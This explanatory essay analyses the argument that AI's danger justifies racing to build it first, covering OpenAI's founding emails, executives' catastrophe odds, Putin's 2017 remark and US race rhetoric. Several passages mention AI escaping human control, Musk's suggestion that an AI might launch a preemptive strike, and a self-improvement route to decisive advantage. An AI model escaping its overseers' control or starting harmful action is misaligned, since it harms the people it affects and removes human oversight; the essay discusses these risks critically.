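# Danger-and-race narratives about AI: how warnings of catastrophe are joined to the urge to build first

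## What the danger-and-race story says and where it began

The danger-and-race story is the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be catastrophic, and that a responsible company or country must therefore build it before a less responsible one does. Founders of AI companies have used it to explain why they started their laboratories, and people in American politics have used it to explain why the United States must stay ahead of China. Danger is usually a reason to go slower, but people who make this argument treat it as a reason to hurry. The main dispute is whether it really is a reason to hurry, and under what conditions.

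Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Neither term has an agreed test, so there is no agreed way to tell when someone has won a race to build either one.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects of it and so suggests a problem, a cause and a remedy. The danger frame presents AI chiefly as a possible catastrophe, which suggests caution, while the race frame presents it chiefly as a contest that one rival will win and another will lose, which suggests speed. A headline can lead readers to adopt either frame without making an argument. The danger-and-race story draws on both frames, but it is an argument, with premises that readers can check.

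### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, it runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI could be catastrophic: it could bring mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
2. Someone will build it anyway.
3. Whoever builds it first gains lasting power.
4. We would be more careful, or better governed, than our rivals.

Therefore we should build it first.

The claim of danger has respectable support, though from expert opinion rather than measurement. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, wrote in Time in 2023 that she had questioned more than 550 of them. Nearly half thought that high-level machine intelligence, if built, would carry at least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction. The story doesn't depend on disaster being certain, only on there being enough danger for the builder's character to matter.

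The story depends mostly on the claim that someone will build the technology anyway. Without that claim, the danger would be a plain argument for stopping, but if no one can stop the technology, the only choice left is who builds it first. Anyone who starts a laboratory because of this belief also adds to the evidence for it, since there is now one more party that will build.

In this story, building AI first matters because the winner's power is expected to last. If latecomers could catch up, a careful party might do better to wait and learn from other people's accidents. Strategists call a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals a "decisive strategic advantage".

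People who claim to be more careful than their rivals only have to show that their project is safer than the others, not that it is safe. That makes the claim easier to defend than it looks. Grace's essay in Time illustrates this reasoning by describing a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reflects that a sprint might drown everybody, "but I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

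Whether the four premises in the list fit together depends on which catastrophe the speaker fears. They fit if the fear is that a tyrant or a careless firm will own an obedient and very powerful machine, because then it matters enormously who builds it. But if the fear is that nobody will be able to control the machine, the builder gains no lasting power by being first, and as Grace put it, "the winner may be advanced AI itself". People who tell the story often move between these two fears without saying so.

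### Companies and countries

The story has a corporate form and a national form. In the corporate form, "we" are a laboratory that takes safety seriously, and the rival is a company that does not. In the national form, "we" are the United States or the democracies, and the rival is nearly always China. Grace combined the two when she summarized the argument to rebut it. In her summary, a more reckless lab may end up controlling the future if a safer one pauses, and her example of a reckless lab was Chinese.

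Companies and countries both argue that "someone will build it anyway," but the argument rests on different facts in each case. A company mostly means competitors under the same government, which could in principle restrain all of these companies at once. A country means a rival outside its laws, which only an agreement or some form of pressure could restrain. Domestic regulation might therefore answer the companies' argument, but it can't answer the countries' argument on its own.

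The claim to be the better builder also changes when a country makes it, because it tends to be about political systems rather than a company's engineering care and corporate structure. But a democracy can contain a reckless laboratory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known versions of the national claim in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an article critical of the whole idea. The appeal to freedom does not establish how carefully American engineers would work at that speed.

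### Two stories that resemble it

Many people want to win an AI race without thinking that AI is especially dangerous. In this plain race story, losing is the only serious danger. The clearest example is *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on the site of his firm, a16z, in June 2023. He wrote that "AI will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it", and dismissed the idea of software that comes to life and decides to kill people. He accepted that AI makes cybercrime and other harmful acts easier, but thought that people could use the same technology for defence (Fortune, 2023). The risk he ranked highest was that China would achieve global dominance in AI and the West would not, and he called on companies, scientists and governments "to drive American and Western AI to absolute global dominance".

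Andreessen's argument lacks the first premise of the danger-and-race story, that AI might be catastrophic. For him, a rule that slows American developers has almost no benefit. If haste turned out to make catastrophe more likely, someone who wants to win because AI might be catastrophic would have to count that against racing, but Andreessen would not. When a speaker mentions both danger and China, one can therefore ask whether the conclusion depends on the danger. The race half is certainly persuasive on its own. By July 2023, Andreessen was saying that his policy conversations in Washington "go very differently" once somebody brings up China, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*.

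People who tell the plain danger story, by contrast, conclude that nobody should build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published a version in Time in 2023, titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. They share the first premise, and usually hold it more strongly, but disagree with the rest. They argue that if no one knows how to control a superintelligence, a careful builder is hardly better than a careless one, and a lead is useless. They also treat "someone will build it anyway" as a prediction about human choices, which humans might still change. Grace, who stopped short of calling for a shutdown, made a similar point in Time, writing that people caught in a ruinous contest can talk, make commitments, check that others keep them, and lobby governments for rules.

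### Altman's email of May 2015

The emails that led to the founding of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, are an early and unusually well-documented statement of the corporate form of the story. They came to light through the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of its founders, brought against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. Toberoff and Parkkinen's *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), a partisan but detailed document by Musk's lawyers, gives his side of the background. At the end of 2013 Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind, then among the most advanced AI companies. He thought the technology too dangerous for one giant private company to hold, and he tried to stop the sale but failed. He then held dinners on how to counter Google and promote safety, and took his worries to President Obama. In March 2015 Altman approached him about an open letter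 asking the US government to regulate AI, and drafting it was, on this account, their first joint project.

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman sent Musk a different idea. The full text is in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes correspondence from court records. Altman had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was "going to happen anyway", it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He thought it could attract many of the field's top fifty or so people. A nonprofit of some kind would hold the technology for the world, the staff would earn what a successful start-up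 pays, and the project would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

The line circulates in two versions. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint*, Musk's lawyers cite the email as their first exhibit and quote Altman as writing "If it's going to happen", without "anyway" and without marking an omission. The newsletter's transcription includes the word. The difference is small, because Altman had already ruled out stopping in the previous sentence, but "anyway" makes him sound more resigned.

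The email gives a compressed version of the four-premise story. Altman stated outright that someone will build AI, and he drew the story's conclusion. He only implied the danger, by asking whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, which there would be little point in asking without a reason to want to stop it. He did not argue that being first confers lasting power or that Google would be a worse owner. In place of the second argument, he proposed nonprofit ownership and promised to support regulation.

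In an email to Musk on 24 June, Altman proposed a laboratory whose mission was "to create the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", a distributed future that in his view "seems the safest". Safety was to be "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed. In the same email Altman suggested holding back the letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. This may have been only a tactic, and in November he proposed a real constraint, in bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI has since published that proposal. Still, within about three months, a plan to ask for regulation had become a plan to start building AI first and seek regulation later.

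Musk supplied the missing claim about power. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that "if they win, it will be really bad news", because he took their philosophy to be "one mind to rule the world". In September 2017, during a quarrel over who would control a new company, two of the other founders turned that worry on him. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's aim was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, might create one. They told Musk it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". The founders had been the careful "we" in 2015, but two years later they did not trust one another with AGI. Their letter directly challenged the fourth premise, although they accepted the other three.

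Altman's private emails to Musk are better evidence of his beliefs than press releases, but they cannot settle whether he believed what he wrote, because he was also pitching to a rich man whose opinions he knew. Toberoff and Parkkinen alleged that he "feigned altruism" and echoed Musk's known fears to win his money and contacts. A jury has since sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial, but it ruled on Musk's legal claims, not on anyone's state of mind in 2015. Musk's own fears seem more consistent. In April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he testified that AI "could kill us all" and traced the founding of OpenAI to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he says once called him a "specieist".

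### From companies to countries

From 2017, the rival in the story was increasingly a country. That year, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Altman also told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites; one official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Two years earlier, Altman had used the Manhattan Project as a name for his own plan. Over the next few years, much of what American companies told Washington was about Chinese competitors and lighter regulation, with no mention of catastrophe. The full story, with both the danger and a race between countries, took hold after the release of ChatGPT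 in late 2022, when Biden administration officials came to think that AGI might be close, that it might arrive suddenly, and that the first country to reach it could keep its lead permanently.

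## Executives who give high odds of catastrophe and keep building

Less than two weeks after emailing Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI", Altman joked about the danger of AI on a conference stage. Since then, the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. Some have given a probability, known in the field as "p(doom)". An executive can give a high estimate and keep building without contradiction, depending on what the estimate refers to and why they think building helps.

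### What they said, and about what

In an on-stage interview in early June 2015, Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Weinberger (2015) included the line in a list of Altman's best remarks from the interview, in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm says we're in*. Altman also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, took the exchange as a sign of real concern. Altman had been more careful than in his joke in a blog post that year, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, where he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a claim that could be true even if the end of humanity were unlikely.

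Altman's later statements describe kinds of disaster without giving odds. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever wrote of "the possibility of existential risk". According to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), he said in September 2026 that AI could go very badly if humanity lost control of the future to it, or if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else. On 30 November he and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, two months after OpenAI paused training of its most capable models at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

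In 2024 and 2025 Musk repeatedly gave odds of 10 to 20%, but for different outcomes. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he had said only that the chance of a bad outcome was "not 0%" (NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*). At the Abundance Summit in 2024, he put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20% (IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care*). That October he gave the same range for the chance that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI*). In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, and he answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", within five to ten years (The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*).

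These cannot all be careful estimates. The chance of annihilation within a decade should be clearly smaller than the chance of AI going bad at all, because AI could go bad in many ways that leave people alive, and extinction could take longer than ten years. Musk most recently gave a figure in a July 2026 interview with The Economist. It was again 10 to 20%, this time for annihilation by autonomous systems and robots, according to Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*. The Economist's own article, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, focuses instead on his mood, reporting that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a day and that he has decided to "look on the bright side".

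Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has raised his estimate, though it may also cover a wider range of outcomes than before. In July 2023 an interviewer asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, and he guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong (Fortune (2023)). In September 2025 another interviewer asked for his p(doom), which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) glosses as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The 25% includes outcomes short of the destruction of humanity, and the two figures leave no room for a mixed result. Yet a year later Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the 25% alongside other people's estimates of extinction.

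Amodei has since objected to putting odds on catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. He published this two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and announced the same day that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (The Business Times' *Beyond our control*).

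Hassabis, at Google DeepMind, declines to give a number. His colleague Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess (Royle, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the odds at 10 to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Ibrahim has still treated the danger as serious. In 2023 she signed the same statement as Altman and Amodei, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war.

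| Date | Speaker | Event and odds | What the company was doing | Reason for continuing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman | End of the world, "most likely" | He ran Y Combinator and had just proposed an AI laboratory to Musk | Inevitability and a worse rival (in his email) | Weinberger; Internal Tech Emails |
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Existential risk possible; no figure | Selling ChatGPT | Benefits forgone; inevitability | OpenAI |
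| July 2023 | Amodei | 10–20% that this "will go wrong" | Developing its own large language models | Influence from inside: developers must find and prevent the bad uses | Fortune |
| July 2023 | Musk | Bad outcome "not 0%" | Launching xAI | Inevitability; influence from inside | NBC San Diego |
| 2024 | Musk | 10–20% that AI ends humanity, later that it "goes bad" | Raising billions for xAI | Benefits forgone | IBTimes UK; Quiroz-Gutierrez |
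| Sept. 2025 | Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Building and selling Claude | Benefits forgone: a 75% chance of a very good outcome | Axios |
| July 2026 | Musk | 10–20% that AI and robots annihilate humanity | Developing AI at SpaceX and humanoid robots at Tesla | Benefits forgone: abundance without work | Fong; The Economist |
| Aug. 2026 | Ibrahim, of Google DeepMind | Extinction "not zero"; no figure | Building frontier models | Benefits forgone, alongside work on the risks | Royle |
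| Nov. 2026 | Amodei | Rejects a fixed probability | Delaying its next model by at least six weeks | A worse rival; benefits forgone; influence from inside | Amodei; The Business Times |
| Nov. 2026 | Altman, Brockman | AI far beyond human understanding may escape control; no figure | Had paused training in September | Conditional: go on under shared limits | NDTV Profit |

### Musk's route from the pause letter to xAI

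In March 2023 Musk and more than 1,000 other people signed an open letter urging a six-month pause in AI development (Fortune, 2023). In April he said he would start a company to rival Microsoft and Google, and he launched it on 12 July, according to Blue Mountain Eagle's *Elon Musk Had a Monumental Week*. That evening he explained his reasoning in an hour-long online conversation with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, which NBC San Diego reported in detail.

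Explaining why he had founded an AI company, Musk said he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, but that did not seem "realistic". He had therefore decided to "grow an AI in a good way", by training it to be "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" rather than programming morality into it. He guessed that such a system would be "pro-humanity", because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. He said that a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, and that "we" should do everything possible to make the bad one less likely.

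Musk could have put the odds of catastrophe at 2% or 40% and still concluded that he should build AI, because that conclusion depends on his claims that nobody can arrange a pause and that his AI would be safer than the ones already coming.

In the same conversation, Musk gave a reason to think a pause was less hopeless than he had just said. He said that Chinese leaders had taken his warnings about superintelligence seriously on a recent trip, and that he thought Beijing would be open to an international framework for regulating AI. Gallagher doubted that such worries would slow China's efforts, and expected Xi Jinping to use the technology to cement "totalitarian control". Musk also suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before they oversee it, but he predicted superintelligence in five or six years, which would leave very little time for rules to have any effect.

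His claim to a safer design was an untested conjecture. A system could be curious about people without caring for them, just as researchers can harm the laboratory mice they study. Even a well-behaved system from xAI would reduce the danger only if it displaced more dangerous systems or changed how other companies built theirs.

Musk could consistently sign the letter and then found a company, because a person can want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. Governments do the same when they favour mutual disarmament but keep their weapons until they get it. But Musk announced his company within weeks of signing the call for a six-month pause, so he gave the pause little chance. A pause by the leading laboratories would also have given a newcomer time to catch up, so his signature is weak evidence of what he believed.

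### Four kinds of reason

The executives' reasons for carrying on fall into four types, and most speakers use several at once. They justify rather different things.

Inevitability is the oldest of these arguments, and Altman's email of May 2015 began with it. The fullest version is in OpenAI's essay of 2023. Its three signatories wrote that the upsides of superintelligence are enormous, that the cost of building it falls each year and that the number of builders is growing quickly. They wrote that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. "So we have to get it right," they concluded. The "we" is ambiguous. If superintelligence is coming regardless, then humanity has to get it right, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI has to build it. Inevitability alone implies that staying out would achieve little, but it doesn't show that joining in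 would do any good. The signatories also didn't think the pace was inevitable, because they suggested in the same essay that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capabilities.

These executives partly justify building AI by pointing to a worse rival. For Altman in 2015 the rival was Google, and for Musk in 2016 it was DeepMind. By 2023 Musk was accusing both OpenAI and Google of developing AI without considering the risks, according to Reuters. Amodei's rival is a type of government. In November 2026 he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He gets angry when people read this as a claim about himself. In 2025 he said the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely, and therefore wants to control the industry, was an "outrageous lie" (Fortune (2025)).

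Only executives who argue from influence claim directly that their company's presence makes everyone safer. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that he and his future co-founders decided, while still at OpenAI, that such a significant technology had to be built well. He now describes a plan in which Anthropic develops safety techniques that other companies can copy and attracts staff with responsible practices, which pushes competitors to match them. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

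A different kind of reason to build AI is the benefits that would be lost without it, which could justify building even if a company's participation made catastrophe more likely. Musk made this argument in 2024, when he said that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario" (IBTimes UK). The benefits are partly personal for Amodei, a former biologist who has said that his father's death drives his sense of urgency (Fortune). Delay would harm people if AI would have cured them. But most of the benefits would still be available a few years later, whereas extinction is permanent, so this is a better argument for building AI eventually than for building it quickly. Acting on it also means accepting a risk on behalf of billions of people who haven't been asked.

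One of Musk's remarks fits none of the four types. When he released xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good, but even if it were not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hetzner (2025) used the remark for the headline *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. Musk may well have been candid, but the remark gives other people no reason to want him to keep building AI.

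### Whether the odds and the building are consistent

Whether executives contradict themselves by warning of catastrophe and continuing to build depends on the difference between two probabilities: the chance of catastrophe if their company takes part and the chance if it stays out. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 25% and 28%. The company then lowers the total risk by three percentage points, and its head can say "25%" in public and keep building without contradiction. If they are instead 5% and 4%, the company is making the world more dangerous, even though the public figure is much less alarming. In the statements above, the executives give at most the first of these probabilities.

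Amodei comes closest to addressing the difference. He writes that Anthropic, if run as intended, could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He also concedes that his Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". His position is coherent if the improvement in other companies' conduct outweighs the time humanity loses to that acceleration. Musk's 2024 argument is coherent only as a bet that the gains are worth the danger.

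Musk's work on AI is inconsistent with a principle he has stated, rather than with the odds he gives for catastrophe. In April 2026 he testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). By his own rule, his company adds to the danger. He might have replied that nonprofits can no longer keep up, but he avoided elaborating because SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was in the quiet period before its stock-market listing.

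In the same trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. Savitt had a client to defend, but his point suggests a sensible test of sincerity. Someone who really believes that taking part lowers the risk should hold their own company to the same standards as the others, accept restraints that work against their own interests, and say in advance what would make them stop.

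The evidence from late 2026 on how much companies give up by slowing down is better than before but still mixed. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that seems right if the company really loses the six weeks. But Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day he announced it, after a fall the week before (The Business Times). Other news may have affected the price, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. The account of what OpenAI gave up by pausing in September comes from OpenAI itself.

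The executives are vaguer about what would make them stop. Amodei writes that if he and his colleagues ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, "we would stop", so the decision would depend on the company's own belief. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*). But Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

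Amodei may sincerely believe that Anthropic lowers the total risk and still be wrong. Showing that he is right would require examples of competitors adopting safety practices that they would not have adopted without Anthropic, and an estimate of how much sooner dangerous capabilities arrived because Anthropic was competing. On the first point, Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He reports that, almost without fail, those companies then become "much more interested" in it. This is a plausible way to influence competitors, but Amodei has a stake in the claim, and companies that become interested in a practice may not adopt it. On the second point, he concedes that Anthropic's participation speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities but doesn't estimate by how much.

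The history of these companies is some evidence against the belief that AI will be safer if careful people build it first. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI to develop AI more safely than Google would. Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which they intended to be more careful, and Musk founded xAI after accusing both OpenAI and Google of carelessness. Each founder may have been right about the company he was reacting to, but together they added three frontier developers that compete with Google and with each other. The world may still be safer than it would have been with Google alone, but anyone who proposes a fourth careful company should have to show that the first three made it safer.

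The people who hold this belief also profit from it. In his January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei called the money at stake a "trap", and Quartz pointed out that he was standing in it himself, "collecting revenue". His judgement that Anthropic helps should therefore persuade outsiders less than the same judgement from someone with nothing to gain, though profiting does not make him insincere or mistaken.

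### Hinton's choice

Hinton gives much the same odds as Musk, but he left Google in May 2023, after a decade there, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his words affected the company. He said Google had acted very responsibly. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have. Altman had given the same argument in 2015 as a reason to start building.

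Hinton and the executives broadly agree on the odds, so something else must explain why he left and they kept building. Hinton was 75 and had no company of his own, so he gave up much less by leaving than a founder would. He did lose whatever influence he had over Google's decisions, but he could then warn about AI without having a product to sell. If the executives are judged by whether their choice lowers the total risk, he should be too, and nobody has measured the effect of either choice. Google kept building after he left, but his departure showed that someone who took the danger seriously could leave without first proving that AI could be stopped.

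## The claim that the winner takes everything, from Putin in 2017 to Trump in 2026

The danger-and-race story depends on the premise that whoever builds advanced AI first gains lasting power. The best-known statement of that premise is a sentence by Vladimir Putin, which people usually quote without the sentences that followed it.

### What Putin told the students

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin held a televised "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region. More than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). His opening remarks did not mention AI. He talked about choosing a career and about competition between countries. He said that some competitors had more people and better technology, and that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty.

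Later in the event, Putin called AI the future of all humankind and said it brought "colossal opportunities" along with threats that are hard to predict. Then he said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." But he also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and said Russia would share what it knew with other countries if it took the lead. The Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) included both points the same day. In the fuller account GantNews carried, he compared this sharing to what Russia was already doing with nuclear technology.

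The full remark is closer to a complaint about monopoly than to a boast. The promise to share deserves some suspicion. Russia sells nuclear reactors abroad but does not share warheads, and any country that is behind has an interest in arguing that no country should monopolize the technology. Still, Putin had told most of the danger-and-race story from Moscow's side, saying that AI brings threats nobody can foresee, that the leader will rule, and that Russia would be a generous leader.

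### How others quoted him

Three days later, Meyer (2017) complained in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that "more excitable outlets" had turned the remark into a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. The complaint had little effect, and by 10 September Axios wrote in *Russia, AI, and the future of war* that Putin's more reassuring words "were lost in the din".

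American security writers found Putin's line about ruling the world useful. Gregory Allen, co-author of a Harvard report on AI and national security, began his CNN opinion piece *Putin and Musk are right* (2017) with that line, and wrote that national security leaders in many countries increasingly agreed with it. An op-ed in The Hill (2017) left out Putin's sentence about unpredictable threats without marking the omission, and used the rest of the quotation as evidence that Russia was not eager to discuss limits on robotic weapons. Michael Horowitz began his journal article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) by crediting Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. A white paper from Harvard's Belfer Center printed the line about ruling the world as an epigraph, next to quotations from Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

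*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, presents Putin's 2017 warning about whoever might lead in AI as an announcement of "Russia's intent to pursue AI technologies". The footnote cites a magazine story, *For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race* (Simonite, 2017), which opens with a joke about schoolchildren getting "tips on planetary domination".

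The worry also reached Congress. After a series of hearings in 2018, Hurd and Kelly (2018), the heads of a House subcommittee, wrote in *Rise of the Machines* that the prospect of an authoritarian country such as Russia or China overtaking the United States was "particularly concerning". They feared losing a "decisive cybersecurity advantage". Their fear was much narrower than Putin's, since their paper dealt only with AI that does specific tasks.

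Musk drew a different lesson. On 4 September 2017 he responded to a Verge article about Putin's remark, according to The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk voices concern on AI's potential to cause World War III* (2017). He wrote that "competition for AI superiority at national level" was the most likely cause of a third world war, and added that an AI might start the war itself, "if it decides that a preemptive strike is most probable path to victory". He had called for government oversight of AI that July (Gajanan, 2017, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*). Musk seems to have accepted that the prize was enormous and concluded that competing for it was dangerous. That makes sense, because a country that expects its rival to rule the world has a reason to attack before that happens, and the more convincing the claim is, the stronger the reason.

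In November 2023 Putin turned his objection to anyone monopolizing AI into a reason to compete. He said that the West's monopoly was "dangerous" and that Russia had to rival it with its own technology, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Must Rival Dangerous Western AI* (2023). But Russia was in no position to win. The Moscow Times' *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (2024) cited a Stanford ranking that put it below Norway and just above Denmark, and said the war in Ukraine had driven out talent and cut off hardware.

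### The claim in Washington

American officials took up the claim with China as the rival. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, was fairly careful. In its 2021 final report, it urged the United States to win a technological competition with China but denied that this competition resembled the race to the moon.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, went much further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). It wanted Congress to fund long government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies top priority under defence procurement rules.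 Altman had compared his own proposed laboratory to the Manhattan Project in 2015. The comparison is loose because, unlike with a bomb, there is no agreed test for whether a country has AGI.

The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race" and opened it by declaring that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes this opening and a later line in which the administration compares the contest to the space race. The plan says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits, a more modest prize than "dominance" suggests. Democrats have made similar claims. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere".

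In September 2026 Trump stated the claim as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues take the line from a New York Times article about Trump's view that a smart president is enough to rein in AI.

People who talk this way may mean only that leading in AI brings money, military strength and influence over standards. That is very likely true, but it is also true of other important industries, and nobody proposes risking extinction to lead in those. The danger-and-race story depends on the far stronger claim that the leader can dominate everyone else and keep doing so. A slogan as short as Trump's could mean either, so an audience can hear the strong claim while the speaker only has to defend the weak one.

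### How a lead could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the strong claim its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The China analyst Dan Wang, whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, summarizes it as a technology sufficient for "complete world domination". The usual account of how someone would gain this advantage involves AI that improves AI, and each step in that account rests on an assumption.

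1. AI systems become able to design and train their successors. This assumes that machines can do all of the research, including deciding what is worth trying, and not only write the code.
2. Each generation builds a better one, and does so faster. This assumes that improvements do not become harder to find more quickly than the machines become better at finding them. It also assumes that chips, electricity and the time that experiments take do not hold the process up.
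3. The leader pulls away. This assumes that rivals begin the same process later and cannot copy or steal the results in the meantime.
4. The leader turns better AI into power over its rivals, perhaps by crippling their military command systems, finding their hidden missiles or building a defence that no missile can penetrate. This assumes that inventions become working equipment quickly and that rivals have no effective countermeasures.
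5. The leader uses this power before the others catch up. This assumes that it is willing to, and that it still controls its own AI.

The faster AI improves, the larger the advantage a given head start provides. Suppose, for illustration, that some measure of AI capability doubles every six months and that the follower is six months behind. The leader is then always twice as capable as the follower. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one week, a six-month lead amounts to 26 doublings, and the leader is about 67 million times as capable. But the follower will still reach the leader's present level in six months unless the leader stops it. Fast progress therefore gives the leader a period of great superiority, and the leader has to act during that period to win permanently.

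According to Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, the leader would have to conquer its competitor, destroy the competitor's ability ever to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation so credibly that it submitted for good. They argue that a government with this aim owes its citizens a public debate on it, because few people would understand "winning the race" to mean a war of domination. The early nuclear age suggests that a leader may not take any of these steps. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

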